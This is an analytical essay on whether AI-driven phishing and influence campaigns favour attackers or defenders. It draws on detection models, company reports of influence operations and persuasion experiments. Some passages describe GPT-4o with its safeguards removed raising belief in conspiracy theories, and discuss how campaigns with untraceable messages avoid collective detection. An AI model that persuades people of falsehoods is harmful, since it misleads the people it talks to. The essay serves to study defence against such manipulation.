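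An attacker who does best by sending only two messages can write them by hand, so automation adds little against a single organization. Lohn and Jackson, like Murphy and Stone, expect it to matter more for organizations previously too obscure to attract tailored attacks. If an attacker sends two messages to each of 100 organizations with strong detectors, about 28 of the attacks should succeed undetected. But if the organizations immediately share every report, the 200 messages become one campaign, and the chance that all of them escape notice is practically zero. Lohn and Jackson therefore think AI phishing may make information sharing more valuable.

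They acknowledge that the strong detector is an optimistic assumption, because software has struggled to recognize AI-written text. They chose the rates to illustrate how the model works, not to predict real outcomes. In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) propose modeling phishing with a Bayesian network, a more flexible method that represents uncertainty explicitly and lets analysts update their estimates as evidence arrives.

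The equations also leave out timing. They count an attack as a failure if anyone reports a message, even after someone else has clicked. That assumption fits an intruder who needs to stay hidden in a network for months, but a fraudster who has already received the money may not care about a report the next day.

### When messages have nothing in common

Lohn and Jackson assume in their model that one report exposes the whole campaign. This is often reasonable for email, because messages with different wording may still share a link, an attachment or header details. A defender who has one message can use these to search for the rest. But Lohn and Jackson accept that the assumption may not always be true.

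If the messages instead have nothing in common, a report exposes only the message it concerns, and the attacker needs just one message that someone clicks and nobody reports. With 10 messages, the chance of success against the strong detector is about 92 percent, compared with 5 percent when one report exposes them all. The peak also disappears, and every extra message raises the attacker's chance of success.

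A large number of messages helps the defender only if the messages share something investigators can trace, such as a group of accounts, a web host, a repeated claim or posting times. Campaigns that aim to persuade a whole population are most at risk of exposure because they have to send many messages. A manipulator who needs only one success can approach a few people and leave little to trace.

### Whether anyone would report manipulation

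An employee who spots a phishing email knows it is an attack and can usually forward it to a security team. But a voter who sees through a misleading post may think it is just another foolish opinion and ignore it, and a voter who believes the post has no reason to report it.

Even people whose names or work a campaign uses may not notice. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes ChatGPT accounts that promoted the International Burke Institute, a self-described expert community whose website listed many prominent scholars. In a sample of 36 articles linked to these experts, 34 were copied from elsewhere on the internet. Fortune (2026) found that one listed author did not know the site was using her name until a reporter contacted her.

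Private conversations also leave no shared record, so if a chatbot talks to a thousand people separately, none of them can see that it is pushing the others in the same direction. The company that runs the chatbot can see this in its logs, but it has no logs if the manipulator runs an open model on his own computers. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) notes that China's strategy for covert online operations emphasizes locally run models, although the two campaigns it describes used ChatGPT.

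A report is useful only if someone can act on it. A bank can stop a payment, and the social network X lets users report misleading posts about elections. But it isn't clear where a woman should report that a friend of six months has been steering her political opinions, and many people would not want a company or government to judge such a complaint. Collective detection therefore seems better suited to fraud and mass posting than to personal influence.

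### How companies found influence operations

When AI developers and platforms explain how they found an influence operation, they usually cite patterns in their records rather than a target's complaint. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a network of about 70 fake local news sites that used the company's Claude models. The network published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, and more than 250 fake accounts on X commented on its stories. On September 11, 2025, its sites published almost identical articles about Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of each other. Anthropic treated this as a sign of coordination and traced the sites, which used the same hosting, to a French advertising agency.

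Developers can also connect messages that look unrelated to readers. Help Net Security's *Fraudsters integrate ChatGPT into global scam campaigns* (2026) includes posts from six X accounts whose text matches a batch of comments from one ChatGPT account. Readers would think six people happened to agree, but OpenAI could see that the text had a single source. For this reason, OpenAI (2025) looks for patterns of behavior instead of judging each exchange alone.

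Large operations also need managers, who want reports. Several operators used AI to write these reports, which gave the AI's developer a description of their campaign. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) describes how OpenAI inferred a "large-scale, resource-intensive and sustained" effort by Chinese law enforcement from one user's status reports. According to Anthropic, some Iranian operators hid their location with foreign phone numbers but repeatedly told Claude which institutions they worked for.

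Anthropic began investigating a pro-Russian operation in the Central African Republic after a tip from outside researchers. Such tips matter because no company sees everything an operation does. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that operators seldom confine themselves to one platform and may use several AI models.

A campaign can continue after it is exposed. OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) describes a Russian operation that the company had exposed a year earlier. The operators came back to ChatGPT and tried other companies' AI tools. According to OpenAI, the operators of one Chinese campaign expected to lose accounts, so they created backups and kept their accounts' activity separate to hide the coordination. Defenders may therefore have to find the same opponent more than once.

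### What reach the campaigns had

Both companies use the Breakout Scale, a six-point scale from the Brookings Institution, to rate how far an operation's material spreads. A high rating does not mean that the material changed anyone's mind. In Category One, the material stayed on one platform and didn't spread beyond the operation's own activity. In Category Two, it appeared on several platforms but still didn't spread beyond that activity. In Category Three, it appeared on several platforms and there were some signs of a real audience.

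Mass posting usually achieved little. Anthropic put the French agency's network in Category Two, along with a Malaysian operation that ran about a thousand fake accounts. The Chinese campaign that criticized US tariffs reached only Category One. The Burke Institute campaign was at the lower end of Category Three, because its Telegram channels typically had 10,000 to 20,000 followers. In October 2026, X suspended more than 13,000 accounts in three suspected foreign networks but did not show that the accounts had changed anyone's vote, according to Khaama Press' *X Suspends More Than 13,000 Accounts in Suspected Iran, Russia and China* (2026).

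Two operations reached further by spreading material through other people. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published in October 2026, calls them Bogus Bylines and Dark Clark. The Iranian operators of Bogus Bylines invented seven journalists and placed almost 100 articles in about a dozen outlets. They also produced batches of social media comments. CoinGape's *OpenAI Bans Russia and Iran-Linked Accounts Over Secret Influence Operations* reports that OpenAI rated the articles Category Four and the social media activity only Category Two. The same operators ran both, so skill alone is unlikely to explain the difference.

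Dark Clark, a Russian operation in Latin America, was the first operation that OpenAI placed in Category Five. Its operators impersonated an education authority in Peru and tricked some schools into holding events about Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist leader whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. KJZZ's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports that a Polish news story about one event led a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament to propose an entry ban on Bandera's supporters.

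The operation also ran a fake research center with local staff. CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation* quotes OpenAI's conclusion that the staff had no idea they were working for a Russian operation. They are an example of participants who had nothing to report because they did not suspect the operation.

These cases show how a campaign with a population-wide goal can depend on a few successes. A single editor or head teacher can pass a message to thousands of people who trust them. If each pitch to an editor has an independent 2 percent chance of acceptance, there is an 87 percent chance that at least one of 100 pitches will be accepted. Readers' average resistance still affects how many of them believe the article, but not whether the newspaper prints it.

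A larger audience also includes more people who can recognize a fake. During protests in Bolivia in May 2026, Dark Clark spread an audio recording in which a supposed water official said the government was about to cut off La Paz's water. 24 Chasa's *OpenAI*, a Bulgarian article that draws on NBC News, reports that the Bolivian government publicly denied it. A denial may reduce the number of people who believe the recording, but it also makes more people aware of it.

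The campaigns seem to have struggled mainly with distribution rather than writing. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) attributes differences in engagement mainly to factors like the popularity of the accounts that posted the material, not to the use of AI-generated content alone. This is consistent with the limit on attention in conversations with AI persuaders.

It remains unclear how much even the successful campaigns changed public opinion (DiResta, 2026, *Production, Persuasion, and Power*). The operators' own figures are little help in answering this. Dark Clark's operators asked ChatGPT to find events for which they could falsely claim credit. Business Today's *OpenAI bans Russian and Iranian accounts over AI powered fake news campaigns* reports that misleading calculations inflated the campaigns' apparent success.

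### The campaigns nobody found

All this evidence comes from detected campaigns. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are 80 noisy campaigns and 20 careful ones, and that investigators find half of the noisy ones but only 1 in 20 of the careful ones. They would find 40 noisy campaigns and 1 careful one, so noisy campaigns would make up 98 percent of the published cases but only 80 percent of all campaigns. If careful campaigns also persuade more people, the published cases would make influence operations look less persuasive than they are.

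Companies' choice of cases may create the opposite bias. Anthropic says its cases are the most notable it has identified, not typical misuse, so the average detected campaign may be even less effective than those it describes. Nobody can tell from the reports which bias is larger. A count of detected campaigns also can't show whether influence operations are becoming more common, because the count rises when detection improves.

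The Breakout Scale is also less useful for goals that need only one success. Someone who spends a year befriending a single official might never appear on it, even if the official ends up doing everything the manipulator wants.

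## When the defense is a rival persuader

The usual defense against a misleading speech is counter-persuasion, in which a rival speaker argues against the manipulator before the same audience. The rival may be an opposing candidate, a defense lawyer, a fact-checker or an AI system, and doesn't have to find and cover every opening a manipulator could use. The outcome, and therefore the effect of scale, depends on how the audience responds to the two speakers together.

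### Ratios and differences

Economists often use one of two contest success functions for rivals who compete directly. The economist Gordon Tullock used the ratio form to study rent-seeking, the effort people spend on winning favors such as a monopoly license. In its simplest version, the attacker's success is

*P*(*A*, *D*) = *A* / (*A* + *D*)

Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, compared it with a difference form, which follows a logistic curve:

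*P*(*A*, *D*) = 1 / (1 + *e*^(*D* − *A*))

*P* can be the attacker's chance of winning or its share of the prize, such as the share of an audience that ends up on its side. Hirshleifer counts election campaigns and lawsuits among the contests such functions describe.

Equal investments give each side 50 percent under both forms. If the attacker invests twice as much as the defender, the ratio form gives the attacker 67 percent at every level of investment. The difference form gives the attacker 73 percent when the defender invests 1 unit and the attacker 2, but 95 percent when they invest 3 and 6, because the gap between their investments grows from 1 unit to 3.

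In the difference form, growth helps whichever side invests more, whether that is the attacker or the defender. If the defender invests twice as much as the attacker, the attacker's success falls from 27 percent to 5 percent over the same range.

Ratio-for-success shows the same thing. To reach 73 percent, the attacker must always invest one unit more than the defender. The ratio is 0.5 when the attacker invests 2 units against the defender's 1, and it rises toward 1 as investment grows, reaching 0.91 at 11 units against 10. To reach 27 percent, the attacker can always invest one unit less than the defender, so the ratio falls toward 1, from 2 when the defender invests 2 units to 1.11 when the defender invests 10. By this measure, the same contest scales offensively if the attacker needs 73 percent and defensively if 27 percent is enough.

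Hirshleifer expects the ratio form to fit battles on uniform ground, where both sides have full information and their weapons never lose effectiveness. He expects the difference form to fit battles with refuges, poor information and a victor who gets tired or distracted, so that the loser keeps something. The choice of form matters most when one side invests nothing. A defender who does so loses everything in the ratio form if the attacker invests anything at all, but keeps part of the prize in the difference form.

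Audiences usually have refuges of this kind. Some voters never hear the manipulator, others forget what they heard, and a candidate who doesn't campaign still gets some votes. The simple ratio form therefore poorly describes contests in which one side stays silent. But this doesn't support the difference form's implication that a million-dollar gap matters as much between two huge campaigns as between two small ones.

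### Convincing a judge who weighs the evidence

One way to choose between the forms is to derive the function from how the audience reasons. In *Contested Persuasion*, Skaperdas and Vaidya do this for a decision-maker who could be a judge, a voter or an official. She is Bayesian, meaning she starts with a degree of belief and revises it by the rules of probability as evidence arrives.

The contest has three steps. Both sides first spend resources to produce evidence in their own favor. The decision-maker then updates her belief, and finally she chooses. Let *q* be her initial probability that the attacker is right, and let *E*ₐ and *E*d be the amounts of evidence the attacker and defender produce. Her odds after hearing both sides are

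*q* / (1 − *q*) × *b* × (*E*ₐ / *E*d)^*m*

The bias factor *b* is above 1 if she gives the attacker's evidence extra weight and below 1 if she discounts it. The exponent *m* measures how strongly she responds to an imbalance in the evidence. Skaperdas and Vaidya assume this power law, noting that people's perception of brightness and loudness also follows one.

If she starts undecided and unbiased, *m* is 1, and each unit of investment produces one unit of evidence, her odds are *A*/*D* and her probability is *A*/(*A* + *D*), which is the ratio form. This is also the attacker's chance of winning if she picks each side with a probability equal to her belief in it. If she instead always picks the side she finds more probable, and the speakers know her bias, there is a threshold beyond which the attacker is certain to win. If the speakers are suitably uncertain about her bias, the attacker's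 chance of winning again takes the ratio form.

Truth affects the contest by making evidence cheaper to produce. Suppose the defender is right, and an equal investment therefore produces four times as much evidence for her as for the manipulator. If both invest equally, the manipulator wins 20 percent of the time. If he invests twice as much as she does, he wins 33 percent of the time, and he needs to invest four times as much for an even chance. These figures depend only on the ratio of the two budgets, so the defender's advantage is the same whether the two sides spend thousands or millions.

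Skaperdas and Vaidya also give each side a fixed stock of organization, such as expertise, databases and access to the decision-maker. A defender's advantage in this stock matters less as both sides invest more. Suppose the defender's existing reputation is worth 10 units of new evidence, so the attacker's chance of success is *A* / (*A* + *D* + 10). An attacker who invests twice as much as the defender has a 15 percent chance when the defender invests 1 unit and a 65 percent chance when the defender invests 100.

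A difference form can come from the same approach if evidence is a matter of chance. Each side either finds a decisive piece of evidence or fails to, and more investment makes finding it more likely. Suppose that whoever is alone in finding evidence wins, and that the decision-maker tosses a coin if both sides find some or neither does. If *H*ₐ and *H*d are the two sides' chances of finding it, the attacker's success is

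½ + ½ × (*H*ₐ − *H*d)

To illustrate, let the chance of finding evidence be 1 − *e*^(−*x*) after an investment of *x*. With the attacker always investing twice as much as the defender, the four versions of the contest give these results:

| Defender's investment | Ratio form | Logistic difference form | Ratio form, defender 10 units ahead | One decisive piece of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 67% | 52% | 2% | 54% |
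| 1 | 67% | 73% | 15% | 62% |
| 3 | 67% | 95% | 32% | 52% |
| 10 | 67% | More than 99.9% | 50% | 50% |

The ratio form shows no scaling, the next two columns show offensive scaling, and the last column rises and then falls, as in OD-scaling. In the last case, extra money helps the attacker only until both sides are almost sure to find their evidence. Even then, the attacker's success falls only to 50 percent, because a rival speaker can only balance the manipulator's case. To push it lower, the defender needs better evidence, not just evidence that is equally easy to find.

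How counter-persuasion scales with investment therefore depends on the form of the contest, which depends on the audience. The decision-maker in Skaperdas and Vaidya's model takes evidence at face value, without considering that a richer side would have found more to say even if it were wrong. If she did consider this, the link between money and influence would be weaker in every column.

### Spending more for the same odds

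A contest that doesn't scale can still be expensive. In the ratio form, suppose both sides value victory at *V* and each unit of investment costs 1. The attacker's expected gain is

*V* × *A* / (*A* + *D*) − *A*

The attacker keeps investing until another unit brings in no more than it costs, which happens when *V* × *D* / (*A* + *D*)² equals 1. The defender faces the same problem, so both invest the same amount, *V*/4. If winning is worth $1 million, each side spends $250,000 for an even chance. They would have the same chance if they both spent $1,000, but then either could gain by spending more.

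Cheaper messages don't improve either side's odds. If a message costs $1, each side sends 250,000. If the price falls to 10 cents, each side spends the same amount but sends 2.5 million, so the odds stay even and the audience receives 5 million messages instead of 500,000. The audience, not the speakers, has to take the time to read or delete the extra 4.5 million.

The result changes if only the manipulator's messages become cheaper. If he pays 10 cents per message and the defender still pays $1, he wins 91 percent of the time, and each side spends only about $83,000. The two sides therefore waste the most when they are evenly matched, and a fall in spending may only mean that one of them is losing.

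*The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* has a similar central result. An extra unit of arms raises a state's chance of winning most when neither attack nor defense has the advantage, so that is when states that fight wars arm most heavily. This helps explain why welfare in the model is lowest at an intermediate offensive advantage and recovers as offense gets stronger. The recovery also depends on decisive wars leaving one state with nobody to arm against.

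That result concerns the welfare of two states and doesn't transfer easily to persuasion. If a manipulator wins quickly, both speakers save money, but the people he misled are worse off and the next manipulator can still approach them. Even for states, the paper urges caution, since governments have often started long wars that they expected to win quickly.

In the difference form, both sides may choose to stay silent. In one of Hirshleifer's examples, each side values the prize at 100 units and a unit of effort has only a small effect on the odds. The first unit of effort then raises a side's expected winnings by exactly one unit, so neither side gains by starting. This cannot happen in the ratio form, where the smallest effort against a silent rival wins the whole prize.

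One side may also give up. Hirshleifer keeps the same effect per unit and supposes that one side values the prize at 400 and the other at 100. The first invests about 66 units. The second invests nothing, because it has a 6.7 percent chance of winning anyway and a serious fight would take more investment than it is worth. In the ratio form, the same two sides would invest 64 and 16 units, and the second would win 20 percent of the time.

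Rival persuaders often have too little incentive to counter a false claim, because the harm it does is spread over many people. A company that profits from a false health claim may have millions at stake, while no single opponent loses enough to pay for a reply. The company can then face little opposition, even if defending the truth would cost little.

### When rivalry brings out the truth

Much of the case for free speech assumes that open competition favors the truth. The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote in 1919 that the best test of truth is the power of a thought to get itself accepted in the market. *Competition and Truth in the Market for News* (Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2008) distinguishes this competition between ideas from competition between media firms. The number of newspapers does not determine how many different views they print.

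Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, ask when a decision-maker can learn everything relevant from people who want to influence her. Their speakers provide verifiable information, so they can leave facts out but can't invent them. If she is sophisticated and well informed about the issue and the speaker's interests, she may not need a second speaker. For example, a car buyer who knows that certificates of good condition exist will assume the worst if a seller doesn't show her one, so every seller who has one will show it.

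Most audiences aren't like this. Milgrom and Roberts find that competition isn't generally enough to inform an unsophisticated listener. But it can reduce or even remove the need for sophistication if the speakers' interests are sufficiently opposed, because one side then wants to reveal what the other wants to hide. The listener doesn't have to notice the missing certificate if a rival seller points it out.

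The argument depends on the fact that a speaker can add information but can't take back what a rival has revealed. Any speaker who would gain from the audience knowing more will reveal more, so facts stay hidden only when neither speaker would gain. Two rival companies may therefore expose each other's faulty products while both keep quiet about a danger their whole industry shares.

Some evidence supports the basic prediction. In a laboratory experiment, Wu and Ye, in *Competition in Persuasion*, compared one sender with two competing senders who revealed information publicly, one after the other. The two revealed more in total, and the first relied less on deliberately noisy signals than a lone sender did. In the model in *Competitive information disclosure by multiple senders* (2020), each sender discloses more as more senders compete for one receiver, and disclosure is complete with infinitely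 many senders.

Adding speakers can also leave an audience less informed. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2019) shows that this can happen when disclosing verifiable facts takes money or effort, because each speaker may disclose less when others might do it instead. For example, a rumor may go unchecked because every newsroom expects another to investigate it.

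Each assumption in the optimistic case can fail when one side is a manipulator:

- **Speakers can't invent facts.** If lying is cheap, the audience may hear two confident and incompatible reports and have no way to choose between them.
- **The right rival exists.** Someone has to know the missing fact, gain from revealing it and be able to afford the reply.
- **The audience hears both sides.** A reply that reaches only half of the people who heard the false claim can correct at most half of them.
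- **The audience pays enough attention to compare them.** Someone who remembers only a headline has no use for the evidence beneath it.

People choose what they read, so the third assumption often fails in politics. If readers prefer news that confirms their views, competing outlets have a reason to supply it. Someone who read them all might get a balanced picture, but most people follow only a few. Chicago Booth's *Truth in Media* reports the critics' point that falsehoods can persist for a long time despite intense competition among news outlets. Adding more outlets doesn't solve this if they split the audience. A private conversation with a chatbot is an extreme case, since no rival hears it or can answer.

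### Competing frames and opposed campaigns

In 2007, the political scientists Dennis Chong and James Druckman ran experiments on how framing, or presenting an issue in terms of one consideration, affects people who hear both sides. One of their issues was whether to allow an extremist group to hold a rally, which a speaker can frame as a question of free speech or of public safety. Competition between frames changed their influence but did not eliminate it. A frame's quality mattered more than how often people encountered it.

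This is evidence against measuring investment by the number of messages. If repeating a weak argument ten times doesn't defeat one strong argument, then a manipulator who can only send more messages gains less than either contest form suggests. But a frame counted as strong if people found it persuasive, so a frightening and misleading frame could be strong.

Chong and Druckman also found, in a 2010 study, that when days or weeks separated competing messages, most people gave more weight to the latest one because the effect of the earlier message had faded. Speaking last could therefore help a defender with a smaller budget, but it could also help a manipulator who releases a false story the night before a vote.

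Field experiments in elections test persuasion where many persuaders are already competing. In 2018, Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 49 field experiments on campaign contact with voters in American elections. Their best estimate was that contact had, on average, no effect on whom people voted for in general elections. Contact long before election day did have effects, but they faded.

If both sides had invested heavily and reached a standstill, we would expect an average effect of zero. In the ratio form, an extra unit of attack raises the attacker's success by about 17 percentage points when each side has invested 1 unit, but by only a quarter of a point when each has invested 100. The result would be the same, however, if voters with firm party loyalties ignored both sides from the start. These experiments measure the effect of one more contact, so they can't show what would happen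 if one side stopped campaigning altogether.

### Debates between AI systems

AI researchers have studied debate as a way for people to supervise systems that know more than they do. Two systems argue for different answers, and a less informed judge picks one. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues tested this with questions about stories that the debaters could read and quote from but the judges could not read. Human judges chose the right answer 88 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent without debaters. Weaker AI judges chose it 76 percent of the time, compared with 48 percent without debaters.

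Khan and colleagues also made the debaters more persuasive by selecting arguments that won over a judge, whether or not they were true, and the judges became more accurate. This is one of the few direct tests of how counter-persuasion scales, and in it more capability on both sides favored the truth. In Skaperdas and Vaidya's terms, the value of being right grew with investment, whereas it stays constant in their ratio-form model.

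The setting was favorable because the answer was in a fixed text, a tool confirmed that quotations were real, both debaters were equally capable, and every judge read both sides. The judges also had no reason to prefer one answer. In 2025, Salman Rahman and colleagues tested debate on more political material, using disputed factual claims about COVID-19 and climate change. People judged the claims more accurately with two opposing AI advisers than with one. The benefit was smaller for skeptics, who had more to correct, than for people whose beliefs were already mainstream.

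Long arguments are a harder problem. A dishonest debater can build a case with so many steps that an honest opponent can't find the faulty one, even while knowing the conclusion is wrong. In 2025, Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed new debate rules to address this and proved that, under certain assumptions, an honest debater could win without far more computing power than the dishonest one. The proof covers arguments whose conclusion doesn't depend on tiny changes in how likely each step is. Whether people's arguments about politics or medicine have this property is an open question that a mathematical proof can't settle.

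None of this tests a manipulator who can choose the audience, the topic and whether to debate at all. Debate seems most promising where an institution can require both sides to appear, as courts do.

### Conspiracy beliefs, up and down

It is hard to persuade people out of a conspiracy theory, because they have often heard the official account and rejected it. In 2024, Thomas Costello and colleagues had people describe a conspiracy theory they believed and then discuss it with an AI system, later known as DebunkBot, that argued against it. Belief fell by about 20 percent on average, and the reduction was still there two months later.

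The average doesn't show how participants differed. In *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation*, Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026) report from their own analysis of the conversations that resistance played a central role among the participants most invested in a conspiracy theory. Some dismissed the chatbot as naive. One told it, "You interpret everything as sunshine and rainbows but the world is much darker." Others objected that it trusted official sources or believed whatever anyone wrote down.

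These participants discounted the evidence because of its source, rather than weighing it and finding it weak. In the Bayesian model, where the attacker is whoever promotes the conspiracy theory, this corresponds to a value of *b* above 1. More facts from the same source would do little to change their minds. Wardle and colleagues add that such conversations might strengthen the beliefs of people who resist, and that short trials measuring only attitudes before and after can miss this. They studied transcripts to learn how people resisted, so their analysis doesn't overturn the average result.

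DebunkBot's success could mean that truth is persuasive, or only that the AI model is persuasive. To separate these explanations, Costello and colleagues later ran experiments, published in 2026, in which Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with GPT-4o. The researchers instructed the model to argue either for the theory or against it. With its safeguards removed, the model raised belief in the theory as effectively as it lowered it. The standard version produced similar results, so the safeguards gave little protection.

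Two further findings were more favorable to defense. A corrective conversation afterward reversed the new beliefs. And when the researchers told the model to use only accurate information, it became much worse at promoting conspiracy theories, so much of its persuasiveness in this case seems to have come from falsehoods. In the political experiments on single persuaders, by contrast, telling a model to invent information did not make it significantly more persuasive. The topics may explain the difference, since plenty of facts support both sides of most policy questions but few support a false conspiracy theory.

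### What being right is worth

These experiments suggest that truth's advantage depends on the conditions of the contest. The accurate side wins more often when both sides argue before the same judge and someone checks the quotations, and its win rate rises as both sides improve. But a false claim can do as well as a true one if a single speaker is unopposed and may say anything.

The corrective conversations fall between these cases. They show that defense can undo earlier persuasion if the defender gets to talk with the same person. The researchers gave everyone in the experiment that conversation, but outside it the defender has to find out who was misled and persuade them to talk for several minutes. If the correction works completely but reaches only 10 percent of them, 90 percent of the false beliefs remain. The speaker who goes first doesn't have this problem because they can target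 anyone.

Having the truth on their side helps persuaders least on questions of value and on claims that nobody can check in time. A debate over whether a city should build more roads may improve the audience's understanding of the costs, but no quoted passage can settle it. In such cases the ratio form may describe the contest fairly well, with the result depending mostly on the relative skill and resources of the two sides.

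### Telling a defensive persuader from an offensive one

Jervis thought that states could partly escape the security dilemma if they could tell each other's defensive forces from offensive ones. This is hard to do with persuasion systems. In the experiments on conspiracy theories, researchers switched the same model between defense and offense by changing its instructions. A government that builds a chatbot to answer foreign propaganda could quickly use it to spread its own, and a rival government has no reason to assume that it won't. Each may then build a larger system in response to the other's, with both spending more and neither gaining an advantage.

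The accuracy result suggests that a commitment to make only accurate, checkable claims could help distinguish an honest defender from a manipulator. The commitment would hardly limit an honest defender, but it would deprive a manipulator promoting conspiracy theories of something it needs. Others could verify the commitment by reading the system's instructions and testing samples of its conversations. This would not catch a manipulator that misleads with selected true facts, which can be deception under Tarsney's broad definition.

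A second sign of honesty could be a speaker's willingness to let a rival reply before the same audience. A reply usually does little damage to an honest case, but it may ruin a manipulator's case by revealing a hidden fact on which it depends. A political chatbot that shows users the best opposing argument, written by the other side, would be hard to use for deception. The sign is imperfect, since a skilled manipulator may expect to win the debate, and an honest scientist may refuse to debate a crank.

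Both signs depend on the speaker's conduct rather than on the technology, and conduct can change quickly. A tank takes years to design, so neighboring countries can watch an army turn toward offense, but an operator can write new instructions for a chatbot in seconds, and outsiders may see no difference until the conversations have taken place.
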